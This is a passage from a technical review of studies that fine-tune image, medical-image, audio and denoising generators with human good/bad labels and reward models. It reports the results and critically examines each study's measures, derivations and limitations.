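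In *HIVE*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a different weight to fine-tune a generator that edits pictures by following written instructions. They trained their reward model on rankings, so its score was not a probability. They weighted each edited picture by exp(reward/β), which leads to the general KL-penalty solution.

The rule of Lee and colleagues cannot directly lower the probability of a bad picture. A picture with a score near zero has almost no effect on training, so its probability falls only because the probabilities of other pictures rise. In contrast, Seo and colleagues gave badly rated captions a negative weight.

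Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on the 23,000 labelled pictures, 16,000 more that only the reward model had scored, and 625,000 pictures from LAION-5B, a large web collection. They trained it for 10,000 steps, each using 256 generated pictures and 256 from the web. Training therefore used each generated picture about 65 times and each web picture about four times. With so much repetition, a generator can start to copy the quirks of its training pictures.

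### Better matches, slightly worse pictures

The researchers used 120 prompts for the human evaluation, half of them with the five objects they had kept for testing. Nine raters compared four pictures from the fine-tuned generator with four from the original. In half of the comparisons, at least seven raters thought the fine-tuned generator's pictures matched the prompt better.

On picture quality, the original generator won a majority of this size in 15 per cent of comparisons and the fine-tuned one in 10 per cent. The full vote count is less clear. For number prompts with familiar objects, the fine-tuned generator received 42 per cent of the quality votes and the original 37 per cent, with a very wide spread. The human judgements are therefore only weak evidence of a loss of quality.

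Lee and colleagues saw that some of the fine-tuned generator's pictures had unnaturally strong colours or duplicated objects, and that the pictures for a given prompt could be less varied. They thought the colours came from similar pictures that had scored well in training. The labellers had judged mainly whether a picture matched its prompt, so they could label a picture of a green dog as good even if the green was garish.

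The researchers also measured how the source of the training pictures affected the result. FID measures the distance between a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones, and a lower score is better.

| Generator | FID | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on human-labelled pictures only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| With unlabelled pictures added | 21.02 | 0.79 |
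| With original training data added as well | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Fine-tuning on the labelled pictures alone nearly doubled the FID. Adding the unlabelled pictures improved both the FID and the mean reward. Adding the original training data then removed more than half of the remaining rise in FID without lowering the mean reward. The human evaluation is better evidence than the mean reward that the pictures improved, because of the risk of reward hacking, but it covers only the final version.

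### Choosing the best 4 of 16

Like Xu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues tried re-ranking without fine-tuning. The original Stable Diffusion made 16 pictures per prompt, and they kept the four with the highest scores. In 46 per cent of comparisons with four random pictures from the same generator, the selected pictures won at least seven of the nine votes on matching the prompt. This was close to the 50 per cent for fine-tuning, and picture quality did not decline.

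Selection works well when the generator already succeeds fairly often. Labellers approved 34.4 per cent of the pictures for number prompts. If every number prompt had this success rate, 16 attempts would include at least four good pictures about 86 per cent of the time. The success rate for a hard prompt such as "Five dogs" may be much lower.

In a direct comparison, the fine-tuned generator's pictures matched the prompt better by at least seven votes in 20 per cent of cases, and the selected pictures did so in 10 per cent. On quality, the selected pictures won in 20 per cent of cases and the fine-tuned generator's in 3 per cent. The table shows the average share of votes on matching the prompt.

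| Type of prompt | Fine-tuned better (%) | Best 4 of 16 better (%) | Tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, familiar objects | 34.4 | 27.2 | 38.3 |
| Count, familiar objects | 32.8 | 35.0 | 32.2 |
| Background, familiar objects | 31.7 | 24.4 | 43.9 |
| Colour, new objects | 40.0 | 23.3 | 36.7 |
| Count, new objects | 53.3 | 27.2 | 19.4 |
| Background, new objects | 33.9 | 21.7 | 44.4 |

Fine-tuning had its clearest advantage over selection in counting new objects such as wolves and tigers, possibly because selection relies on the reward model's score for each new picture, which may be less reliable for objects without labels. But for the same prompts, the selected pictures received 52 per cent of the votes on quality.

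Selection requires generating four times as many pictures for every request, while fine-tuning is done once, at the start. Developers can combine the two by selecting from the fine-tuned generator's pictures. However, Zhang and colleagues found in picture editing that feedback doesn't help if every attempt has the same fault. Their system still often failed at counting.

Lee and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to do better, because it samples new pictures during training, but they left it for later work.

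Since then, programs have taken over much of the work of checking count and colour. *IRIS* (2025) describes GenEval, a test in which an object detector looks for the requested objects, CLIP identifies their colours, and each picture gets a 0 or a 1. By May 2026, many generators did so well on GenEval that *EPIC* (2026) called it substantially saturated and used it only as a secondary measure. Producing the kinds of pictures that Lee and colleagues paid people to judge in 2023 is therefore no longer a hard test for a generator. However, *EPIC* also found signs that the detector had become unreliable for newer pictures.

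### One pathologist's verdicts on cell images

In June 2023, Sun, Butte and colleagues applied the method of Lee and colleagues to images of bone-marrow cells in *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*. Only a specialist can tell whether such an image is realistic. Researchers would like to train diagnostic programs on synthetic images because hospitals often cannot share patient images, and rare conditions produce few of them.

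Sun and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 2,048 real images, 128 for each of 16 cell types. The model took the name of a cell type and produced a 64-by-64-pixel image. The researchers had also tried to adapt Stable Diffusion, but its images looked too artistic to pass as real bone-marrow slides.

A pathologist then judged 3,936 synthetic images against seven criteria, including the size of the cell, the shape of its nucleus, and the colour of the cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus. The pathologist labelled an image implausible if it failed any criterion, but did not record which ones it failed, because a full checklist would have taken too long.

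In this study, a label of 1 means that the image is implausible, the reverse of the labels used by Lee and colleagues. The published training loss is therefore ambiguous, because it multiplies each image's log-likelihood by the reward model's output. If that output were the predicted probability that the image is implausible, fine-tuning would make the model produce more bad images. But the appendix describes the output as a plausibility score, and the images improved, so training presumably weighted each image by the predicted probability that it was plausible.

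### Real images with shuffled names

The reward model had to recognise both flawed cells and well-formed cells of the wrong type in synthetic images. The pathologist's verdicts mostly gave examples of flawed cells, so Sun and colleagues added examples of wrong types by giving the real images random cell-type labels. They treated an image as implausible if its new label differed from the true one.

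Like the prompt-picking task of Lee and colleagues, this step creates extra labels by pairing images with the wrong descriptions. There were 16 names to draw from, so about 15 in every 16 real images got a wrong name. The reward model might have learnt from this imbalance that real-looking images are usually bad, but adding the real images improved the final results.

The fine-tuning loss had the same two parts as Lee and colleagues' loss. One part weighted synthetic images in proportion to their reward, and the other used real images with their correct names to keep the generator close to its original training data.

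### From 21 to 75 per cent plausible

An expert pathologist then judged 400 images from the original generator and 400 from the fine-tuned one, with 25 of each cell type in each set. The share of images judged plausible rose from 21 to 75 per cent overall, and it rose for every cell type. The table compares these results with the verdicts the researchers had collected for training.

| Cell type | Plausible during labelling (%) | Plausible at evaluation, original generator (%) | Plausible at evaluation, fine-tuned generator (%) |
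|---|---|---|---|
| Basophil | 14 | 16 | 100 |
| Mast cell | 34 | 40 | 92 |
| Pronormoblast | 38 | 44 | 96 |
| Monocyte | 32 | 12 | 40 |
| Myelocyte | 51 | 8 | 56 |
| Myeloid blast | 54 | 20 | 84 |
| Polychromatophilic erythrocyte | 55 | 20 | 76 |
| All 16 types | 38 | 21 | 75 |

The starting figure of 21 per cent is surprisingly low, because during labelling the pathologist had accepted 38 per cent of images from the same original generator (1,484 of 3,936). Chance cannot explain the 17-point gap, since random samples of 400 would typically differ from the true share by only about 2.4 points. The mix of cell types does not explain it either, because the labelling figure is still 37 per cent when every type has equal weight.

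The judge's standard may have become stricter, or the evaluation images may have differed from the labelled ones in some other way. A judge who was stricter about everything would have accepted a smaller share of images of every type, but the share fell for only 11 of the 16 types and rose slightly for mast cells and pronormoblasts. The pathologist may have learnt to spot certain recurring flaws, or the original images may have looked worse next to the improved ones. Sun and colleagues do not report whether the same person judged both stages, or whether the judge knew which generator made each image.

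If the judge was equally strict with both sets of 400, comparing 21 with 75 per cent is fair. If the improved images made the older ones look worse, 38 per cent is a better baseline, and fine-tuning still about doubled the share of plausible images.

### Training a classifier on the synthetic images

Sun and colleagues also tested the images without relying on a judge's opinion. They trained classifiers on synthetic images to recognise the 16 cell types, then tested them on real images. The F1 score here combines the share of cells assigned to a type that belong to it with the share of that type's cells that the classifier finds.

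| Training images for the classifier | F1 on real images |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 60.3 |
| Synthetic, automatic feedback | 63.5 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's verdicts only | 71.8 |
| Synthetic, verdicts plus real images with shuffled names | 75.8 |
| Real | 79.0 |

The full method closed more than four-fifths of the gap between training on synthetic images and training on real ones. Most of this gain came from the pathologist's verdicts, which were based on seven criteria. With automatic feedback, a classifier checked only whether each synthetic image looked like the right cell type, and F1 rose by only about 3 points.

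Fine-tuning also made the images more varied, although the pathologist had not judged variety. Coverage, the share of real images with a close synthetic counterpart, rose from 57.0 to 84.6 per cent. By contrast, Lee and colleagues' fine-tuned generator sometimes produced less varied pictures.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 10 and 50 per cent of the judgements. They report that 10 per cent, about 394 images or 25 per cell type, was enough for a significant improvement. The classifier kept improving as they added more judgements. A specialist can judge a few hundred images in a manageable amount of time.

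The pathologist also taught the generator to distinguish two kinds of neutrophil, a type of white blood cell, that shared a single label in its original training data. One kind has a horseshoe-shaped nucleus and the other has a nucleus with several lobes. A high share of the horseshoe kind can indicate an infection. The pathologist labelled the two kinds, Sun and colleagues trained another model to recognise them, and fine-tuning used that model's score alongside the plausibility reward. The generator could then produce either kind on request. In a test of the new categories, classification accuracy was 71.9 per cent.

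### Replacing the pathologist

Later researchers tried to reduce expert labour. *IMPROVE* (2024) claims that a different diffusion model design can make medical images substantially more plausible without any expert feedback.

In *Doctor Approved* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a dermatologist wrote checklists for skin diseases, each with five yes-or-no criteria covering the location, type, shape and size, colour, and texture of the marks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, applied the checklist to each synthetic image in place of an expert, and a program combined the five answers into a good/bad label.

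Wang and colleagues compared reward-weighted likelihood, which Sun and colleagues had used, with a method that learns from pairs of images without a separate reward model. The pairwise method worked better. Adding its images to the training data of a classifier for 20 skin conditions improved accuracy by 9.02 per cent.

*CRAFT* (2026) takes its reward from a pre-trained model of images and text. One part of the reward measures how strongly this model associates a synthetic image with the correct disease, based on what it learnt from real images. Another part measures how closely the synthetic image resembles a real one, because a generator can otherwise exaggerate the signs of a disease. The automatic feedback of Sun and colleagues also checked for the correct category, but it worked much less well than the pathologist's feedback. The criteria may therefore matter as much as whether the judge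 is a human or a machine.

### Missing and misplaced sounds

Text-to-audio generators turn a description such as "A baby cries while waves crash onto the shore" into a recording. One of them, TANGO, often left out a sound or put the sounds in the wrong order. In *BATON*, Liao, Han and colleagues (2024) used good/bad labels to correct both mistakes.

The language model GPT-4 wrote captions that combined two or three common sounds, and the researchers edited some of them. TANGO then made five ten-second clips for each of 962 captions, 4,810 in total. People labelled 2,763 of the clips, and the reward model scored the rest.

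For captions with two sounds, a clip was good if it contained both in any order. For captions with three, it had to contain all of them in the right order. The annotators accepted 56.1 per cent of the two-sound clips and 37.8 per cent of the three-sound clips. They marked 15.5 per cent of the two-sound clips as uncertain.

The reward model was a small network on top of CLAP, which matches sounds with text much as CLIP matches pictures with text. Liao and colleagues trained it with cross-entropy. They also tried squared error, which made little difference to the fine-tuned generator.

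The fine-tuning loss shows how reward-weighted likelihood works in a diffusion model:

average over generated clips of [r · (error in predicting the noise)²] + w · average over original recordings of [(error in predicting the noise)²]

The loss multiplies each clip's noise-prediction error by its reward r, so clips with high rewards count for more in training. The published derivation of this loss contains a mistake. It multiplies the generator's probability p by exp(r) and then treats the logarithm of the product as r · log p. The correct logarithm is r + log p, in which the reward would have no effect on how the generator changes. A separate argument in the appendix does support the loss. The exact probability of a clip is hard to compute, but the noise-prediction error comes from an upper bound on −log p, and multiplying both by a reward of zero or more preserves the bound. The argument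 fails for negative rewards, so it does not cover rules that make bad outputs less likely.

### What listeners heard

Liao and colleagues tested the generator on AudioCaps test captions that mention two or three sounds. AudioCaps is the collection of recordings TANGO had trained on. Forty people rated the clips from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Two sounds, before | Two sounds, after | Three sounds in order, before | Three sounds in order, after |
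|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the caption, listeners | 3.70 | 4.42 | 3.83 | 4.41 |
| Sound quality, listeners | 4.05 | 4.55 | 4.15 | 4.68 |
| Match to the caption, CLAP (%) | 33.0 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 41.9 |
| Distance from real recordings, FAD (lower is better) | 2.81 | 3.02 | 4.02 | 4.31 |

The listeners' ratings are stronger evidence than the CLAP scores, because the reward model was built on CLAP. Listeners thought the fine-tuned generator sounded better, but its clips were slightly further from real recordings by FAD, the other measure of quality. The same groups of listeners rated both match and quality, so they may have rated a clip's quality higher because it had all the right sounds.

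The researchers also checked whether the improvement came from the human verdicts or just from more training data, as it had with eBay's translations. The table shows the CLAP score on captions with three sounds.

| Further training | CLAP (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.9 |
| Original recordings | 36.1 |
| Original recordings and human-labelled clips, without using the verdicts | 36.2 |
| Original recordings and all generated clips, without using the verdicts | 37.5 |
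| The full method, with reward weights | 41.9 |

Extra training data accounts for 1.6 points of the 6-point gain, and the reward weights account for the other 4.4. Using only the clips with human labels gave 38.8, as did using only the unlabelled clips that the reward model had scored. Using both gave 41.9.

Leaving out the original recordings reduced the score to 39.7, and giving them too much weight also lowered it. The score was highest at w = 0.5 and fell to 39.4 at 0.25 and 37.7 at 1. Liao and colleagues made these comparisons on the test captions, so the figure of 41.9 may be slightly too high. Still, every value of w they tried beat the original generator on captions with three sounds.

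### Simple criteria, thousands of labels and the original data

All three studies gave people fairly clear criteria. Lee and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both thought that harder questions, such as the artistic merit of a picture or the emotion in a sound, would need more detailed feedback. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) followed this division in work on preventing harmful pictures, using good/bad labels and the squared-error loss of Lee and colleagues for clearly defined content such as nudity, and rankings for less clearly defined content.

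Some cases remain borderline even when the criteria are clear. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes a later test of reward models on 27,500 pictures, each with three human labels. Annotators could answer "inconclusive", which counted as half a good label.

The number of labels ranged from 2,763 for sounds to 27,528 for pictures, including the skipped ones. Each study built its reward model on a network that had already learnt to represent pictures, cells or sounds, which probably helps to explain why a few thousand labels were enough. A field without a suitable pre-trained network might need more.

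All three groups also trained on real data during fine-tuning. For the cell images and the sounds, these data included reference outputs for the generator's task: real cells with their correct names, and real recordings with captions. Lee and colleagues used general web pictures, which are unlikely to include many green tigers or cakes on the moon, so their study comes closest to fine-tuning without labelled target data. But the web pictures were still examples of the ordinary pictures that their generator had to make. A developer who adapts an image denoiser to a new kind of noisy picture, with no clean versions available, has no such examples.

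## August 2023: adapting an image denoiser to a new domain without clean targets

An image denoiser removes specks or grain from a picture. Developers usually train one on pairs of noisy pictures and their clean originals. In *Domain Adaptation based on Human Feedback for Enhancing Generative Model Denoising Abilities*, Park and Kang (2023) adapted a denoiser to a new kind of picture without any clean originals of that kind, using only good/bad labels on its outputs.

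The two researchers, at South Korea's National Institute for Mathematical Sciences, started from the common problem that a denoiser may work well on seven out of ten unfamiliar images and fail on the other three. They wanted to fix the failures without making the good results worse, and they took the idea of using human feedback from ChatGPT and from Lee and colleagues' work on Stable Diffusion.

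### A denoiser trained only on zeros

The generator was pix2pix, an existing system that turns one picture into another. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator makes a picture, and a discriminator estimates the probability that the picture is a real clean original. The discriminator also receives the noisy input, so it can check whether the two pictures belong together. The generator's training tries to lower

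log(1 − D(z, G(z)))

where z is the noisy picture, G(z) is the generator's output and D is the discriminator's estimate. The discriminator trains in the opposite direction, so the generator has to keep improving to fool it.

A GAN can produce a clean picture with the wrong shapes in it, so pix2pix has a second loss, the absolute difference in brightness between each pixel of the output and the same pixel of the clean original.

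The source domain was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Park and Kang used only the zeros because they wanted a generator trained on a very narrow range of images. They describe a training set of 6,000 zeros but also say they trained on 1,000 pairs. They enlarged each picture from 28 by 28 pixels to 256 by 256 and added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels white or black, and Gaussian noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a small random amount.

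The target domain was Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of ten types of fashion item in the same small format. The researchers enlarged these pictures too and added similar noise. The denoiser cleaned some of them well, but with others it left noise or produced a broken picture, a failure that Park and Kang call collapse.

### Ten thousand verdicts on clothes

Human evaluators then judged the denoiser's output for each of the 10,000 pictures in the Fashion-MNIST test set. They marked an output good if it was clean, and bad if it was still noisy or had collapsed.

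The reward model had the same architecture as the pix2pix discriminator and took the noisy input and the denoised output. Park and Kang trained it on the verdicts with cross-entropy, coding good as 0 and bad as 1. Its score r is therefore the predicted probability that an output is bad, and p(good) is 1 − r.

The noisy input could help the reward model reject a clean picture of the wrong garment. However, the model may not have learned to do so from the verdicts, because the bad examples were noisy or broken pictures rather than clean pictures of something else. Lee and colleagues and Sun and colleagues had created mismatched examples to teach their reward models this distinction, but Park and Kang did not.

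### Sending the gradient through the reward model

Fine-tuning started with a copy of the old generator and used three losses. The first is the reward loss:

−log(1 − r)

Since 1 − r is p(good), lowering this loss raises log p(good). The loss equals the cross-entropy for an output marked good, which is about 2.30 when r is 0.9 and about 0.105 when r is 0.1.

Park and Kang's method treats the denoiser as returning one image for each input and changes that image directly, whereas reward-weighted likelihood and policy gradients adjust the probabilities of sampled outputs.

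This is possible because the reward model is a neural network, and a program can calculate how r would change if any pixel of the output became slightly lighter or darker. The program then calculates how each pixel depends on the generator's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The chain rule of calculus combines the two:

change in loss per weight = the sum, over all pixels, of (change in loss per pixel) × (change in pixel per weight)

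The result is the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. The gradient passes back through the reward model to the generator, but the reward model's weights stay frozen.

Failures have the most influence on this training. Networks of this type usually compute a raw score and map it to the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid. The slope of the reward loss with respect to the raw score is then exactly r, so it is nine times as large for an output with an r of 0.9 as for one with an r of 0.1.

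The gradient is also much more detailed than the human judgements. A person only said "bad", but the reward model gives a direction for each of the picture's 65,536 pixels. These directions are guesses based on what distinguished good outputs from bad ones in the training data. They can lead to a well-restored shirt that the old generator could never have produced, or to a meaningless pattern that scores well.

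In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest pictures, so it can learn to reject such patterns. The frozen reward model works like a discriminator that has stopped learning. It was also never trained on a real clean picture from Fashion-MNIST, since all its good examples came from the old generator.

### Two losses that hold the generator in place

Park and Kang called the second loss the consistency loss:

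s · |old output − new output|

The vertical bars stand for the absolute difference between the two pictures, pixel by pixel. The switch s is 1 if the reward model gave the old output an r below 0.2, meaning a predicted chance of more than 80 per cent that it was good, and 0 otherwise. When s is 1, the old output substitutes for the missing clean original. When s is 0, this loss has no effect and the generator is free to change the picture.

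Unlike a KL penalty, the consistency loss preserves only the old generator's good outputs. It uses the reward model's score rather than the human label, so it could also work on pictures nobody has judged.

The third loss compares the generator with a recent copy of itself:

|recent copy's output − new output|

The training program saves and freezes a new copy of the generator at regular intervals. The loss discourages sudden changes, but it cannot stop a slow drift, because each new copy includes the drift so far.

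The total loss is

reward loss + 0.9 · consistency loss + 0.1 · recent-copy loss

Suppose the old generator cleaned a picture of a sandal well, with an r of 0.05, but left a picture of a shirt full of specks, with an r of 0.9. The consistency loss keeps the new output for the sandal close to the old one. For the shirt, the reward loss strongly pushes the output to change, and only the recent-copy loss slows that change. The same weights process both pictures, so training has to find a change to the weights that improves the shirt without altering the sandal.

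Lee and colleagues, and later Wang and colleagues, kept their generators from changing too much by continuing to train them on real pictures. Park and Kang's two losses need only the noisy inputs from the target domain.

### Measuring the result

To test the denoiser, the researchers compared its outputs with the clean originals, which they had kept out of fine-tuning. They used two measures. The first was PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. If brightness runs from 0 to 1,

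PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(average squared pixel error)

The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher is better. A rise of 3 dB means about half the squared error.

The second measure was SSIM, the structural similarity index. It compares small patches of the two pictures and reaches 1 when they are identical. For one patch, the usual formula is

SSIM = [(2·m₁·m₂ + c₁) / (m₁² + m₂² + c₁)] · [(2·s₁₂ + c₂) / (s₁² + s₂² + c₂)]

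where m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness of the two patches, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, s₁₂ is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants.

A patch can have a good PSNR but a poor SSIM. Suppose a patch of the clean original is a flat grey, and the denoiser adds a faint texture with a standard deviation of 0.03. The PSNR is about 30.5 dB, which is good for this experiment. But with the usual c₂ of 0.0009, the SSIM is only 0.5, because the clean patch has no structure for the texture to match.

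| Generator | Fashion-MNIST, PSNR (dB) | Fashion-MNIST, SSIM | Digits, PSNR (dB) | Digits, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (noisy pictures) | 13.23 | 0.07 | 14.72 | 0.12 |
| Before fine-tuning | 24.18 | 0.80 | 29.26 | 0.94 |
| All three losses | 25.68 | 0.84 | 29.36 | 0.95 |
| Without the consistency loss | 25.00 | 0.68 | 24.20 | 0.66 |
| Without the recent-copy loss | 25.30 | 0.83 | 29.10 | 0.95 |
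| Reward loss alone | 17.97 | 0.58 | 20.66 | 0.82 |

Fine-tuning with all three losses raised the average PSNR on Fashion-MNIST by 1.50 dB, which means about 29 per cent less squared error. The score on digits hardly changed, although fine-tuning used no digits. Preserving the good outputs for clothes was apparently enough to preserve the model's ability to denoise digits.

People had judged the 10,000 test pictures, so the generator might have improved only on those. Park and Kang also ran it on the 60,000 pictures in the Fashion-MNIST training set, which nobody had judged. PSNR rose from 24.27 to 25.75 dB, almost the same gain as on the test pictures. Both sets came from the same collection, so the result shows that the improvement extends to new pictures of the same kind, but not that it extends to another domain.

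### What the 94 per cent means

Park and Kang report "an overall increase of 94%" in PSNR on the test set. This must be the share of pictures that improved, because they then describe "the remaining 6% of the cases", in which PSNR fell. It cannot be the rise in PSNR itself, because that would have taken PSNR to about 47 dB.

The other published figures support this reading. The pictures that improved gained 1.61 dB on average, and the rest lost 0.12 dB:

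0.94 × 1.61 − 0.06 × 0.12 ≈ 1.51

This matches the overall gain of 1.50 dB, apart from rounding.

Many of the 94 per cent probably improved too little for anyone to notice. Gains ranged from 0.0001 to 18.21 dB, and their standard deviation of 2.78 dB was well above their average, which suggests many small gains and a few very large ones. The standard deviation of PSNR across the test set also fell from 5.57 to 3.91 dB, as one would expect if fine-tuning mainly repaired the worst failures, which was Park and Kang's aim.

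### The reward loss alone made the denoiser worse

Training on the reward loss alone lowered PSNR to 17.97 dB and roughly quadrupled the generator's squared error. Details and shapes disappeared from the pictures. Park and Kang do not report the reward model's scores for these outputs, but the training aimed only to raise them. This is probably reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reward hacking also fills the pictures of larger generators with artefacts.

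Yet the reward loss must have started the improvement in the full method, because the other two losses are zero at the beginning of fine-tuning, when the new generator, the old generator and the recent copy are identical. The experiment has no control with shuffled verdicts, like the one that showed eBay's star ratings were useless, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on the evaluators' judgements.

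Without the consistency loss, PSNR on clothes was still 0.82 dB higher than before fine-tuning, but SSIM fell from 0.80 to 0.68 and PSNR on digits fell by about 5 dB. The sample pictures had an unnatural texture. The generator may have corrected some large errors, which raises PSNR, while adding faint marks to areas that should have been smooth, which lowers SSIM.

Park and Kang removed the consistency loss by setting its weight to 0, but their formula then also raises the weight of the recent-copy loss from 0.1 to 1. Some of the difference in this comparison could come from that increase.

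The recent-copy loss itself mattered less. Removing it lowered PSNR on clothes by 0.38 dB and barely changed SSIM, although the researchers saw more flaws in the sample pictures.

### How far the experiment supports the method

The target domain had no clean originals for training, but it had 10,000 human labels. If each label took three seconds, the judging would take more than eight hours, which may still be far easier than obtaining clean originals. Sun and colleagues improved their cell images with about 394 labels, but Park and Kang did not test how the number of labels affects the result. They also do not say how many people judged each picture or how often the judges agreed, though they acknowledge that personal ideas of "good" may differ and affect the result.

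The task was also unusually easy. The original pictures had only 784 pixels each, and enlarging them made them smooth. Park and Kang seem to have added the noise after the enlargement, so single wrong pixels would have stood out against shapes many pixels wide. They did not compare their method with a median filter, a standard remedy for salt-and-pepper noise that replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbours and needs no training.

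PSNR and SSIM require clean originals, which existed here only because the researchers had added the noise themselves. A developer with only real noisy photographs could not use these measures to choose settings such as the threshold of 0.2 or to decide when to stop training. People would have to judge the new outputs. Park and Kang did not ask people to judge the fine-tuned generator's pictures, so the share that people would call good before and after fine-tuning is unknown.

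Park and Kang also don't compare their method with unsupervised domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled target data and no human verdicts. For example, in *Image to Image Translation for Domain Adaptation*, Murez, Kolouri and colleagues (2017) trained a network to extract features that look alike in both domains but still contain enough information to reconstruct the pictures. They tested it on recognising and segmenting images rather than on denoising. A closer comparison would have been the 2019 method Park and Kang cite, which applies domain adaptation to denoising photographs.

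They argue that their goal differs from that of ordinary adaptation, which reduces the overall gap between two domains but may leave some outputs that fail by human standards. Feedback could then correct those outputs. This is a reasonable case for using both methods together, but their experiment starts from a generator with no adaptation, so it cannot show whether feedback improves a generator that has already been adapted in the ordinary way.

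Park and Kang also concede that the old generator must produce some good outputs in the new domain. If every output were bad, the reward model could minimise its loss by predicting "bad" every time. Its score would then hardly depend on the pixels, so its gradient would be no use for training the generator.

### Keeping the reward model up to date

Later research on face restoration tested the effect of keeping the reward model frozen. *DiffusionReward* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned diffusion models that repair blurred, noisy or compressed portraits. Like Park and Kang, Wu and colleagues sent the gradient through the reward model into the generator. They trained the reward model on 117,540 pairs of pictures. Half of the pairs included the clean original, which was automatically labelled the better picture. People compared some of the remaining pairs, and a classifier trained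 on their choices labelled the rest.

Two other losses constrained the generator. One kept each restored face close to the clean original, and the other limited changes to the generator's weights. The table gives two automatic estimates of image quality for one of the generators.

| Training | MUSIQ (higher is better) | Aesthetic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting generator | 74.46 | 5.79 |
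| The two holding losses only | 54.70 | 5.66 |
| With a frozen reward model | 71.12 | 5.61 |
| With a reward model updated during training | 74.82 | 5.85 |

With the frozen reward model, both scores ended below the starting generator's, and the faces developed acne-like marks. Updating the reward model removed the marks. The final scores were only slightly better than at the start, but the facial features were closer to their positions in the original portraits.

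Each update trained the reward model to score the clean original above the generator's latest output. Park and Kang had no clean originals, so they would have had to collect new human judgements instead, but their experiment had only one round.

### Using example pictures instead of verdicts

*Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, June 2025) described GAN-RM, a reward model that needs no human judgements of the generator's outputs. The developer supplies a few hundred examples of the kind of picture the generator should make. The reward model learns to distinguish these examples from the generator's own pictures, as a discriminator does, and its score is the estimated probability that a picture belongs with the examples.

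For picture quality, Liu and colleagues used 500 images from a collection called JourneyDB. They built the reward model on CLIP and trained it with cross-entropy. Because 500 examples are few, they also scored more of the generator's pictures and added the best ones to the training data as partly good examples, with a label of

exp(−a · rank)

where a is a positive constant. The label is smaller for pictures further down the ranking.

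Liu and colleagues had the generator make ten pictures for each prompt, used this reward model to pick the best and the worst, and fine-tuned the generator to make the best more probable relative to the worst. They did not send the gradient through the reward model. They then retrained the reward model on the new generator's pictures and repeated the process. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID fell from 72.06 to 66.20 after one round, 64.98 after two and 63.61 after three.

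The comparison pictures for this FID also came from JourneyDB, so a generator that imitates the examples gets a better score. A small human test gives more independent support. Fourteen volunteers compared pictures for 50 prompts and chose those from the fine-tuned generator in 74.4 per cent of cases.

The method also did well compared with fine-tuning on a million human comparison labels. On ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored −0.04 before fine-tuning, 0.18 after training on the million labels and 0.24 after training with GAN-RM. The larger generator SDXL scored higher with the million labels (1.03) than with GAN-RM (0.89).

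GAN-RM could suit a denoiser if the developer has some clean pictures from the target domain, even if none is a clean version of a noisy one. A few hundred clean photographs of clothes might replace 10,000 human judgements. But GAN-RM scores only the output, so the denoiser would need another loss to stop it turning a noisy sandal into a clean boot. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model also depends on the quality of the examples. If nobody has clean pictures of the target kind, as with some scientific instruments, human judgements are still an option, as long as people can recognise a good result.

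### Human feedback on restored photographs since 2025

Recent studies have applied feedback to more realistic restoration tasks, often super-resolution, which turns a small or blurred photograph into a larger, sharper one. The generator has to add detail that the input does not contain, and people can judge whether that detail looks right.

In *DSPO*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) asked ten image-processing professionals to choose the best and worst of four restored versions. The professionals judged 2,500 separate regions, such as individual objects, in 500 pictures, because a picture that looks sharper overall can still contain a badly invented detail. The researchers fine-tuned the generator directly on these choices, without a reward model. On two sets of real photographs, people preferred the results in 73.6 and 75.6 per cent of comparisons on average.

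This fine-tuning used no clean originals, but the 500 pictures came from the same collection as the generator's first training data. Unlike Park and Kang's experiment, it therefore did not test adaptation to a new domain. It still suggests a weakness in Park and Kang's labels, which apply to a whole picture and do not identify the part that is wrong.

Super-resolution also shows the limits of PSNR and SSIM. *RefReward-SR* (Song, Quan and colleagues, 2026) collected human rankings of 18,796 restored pictures and checked how often various measures matched people's choice of the better of two pictures. The human judges agreed with one another 84.7 per cent of the time. SSIM matched their choice 51.8 per cent of the time and PSNR only 41.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Both measures penalise a plausible detail if it is slightly out of place. They suit Park and Kang's simple pictures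 better, because the denoiser had much less to invent, but they still cannot replace a human test.

The reward model of Song and colleagues took both the low-resolution image and the restored picture as input, and its output matched human judgements 85.0 per cent of the time. They used it to fine-tune a generator, along with an automatic quality score and a measure of distance from the clean original. Fifteen volunteers then compared pictures from several generators. They preferred the fine-tuned generator's pictures in 72.7 per cent of its comparisons, and those of the version before fine-tuning in 60.2 per cent.

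When the distance from the clean original was left out, the results moved further from the original, although automatic quality estimates went up. Park and Kang saw a similar effect without their consistency loss.

Other researchers have replaced human judges with models that can interpret images. *Restore-R1* (2025) uses such a model to score restored images, then uses the scores to train an agent to choose a sequence of restoration tools. This training needs no clean originals or human judgements, but it doesn't improve the tools themselves.

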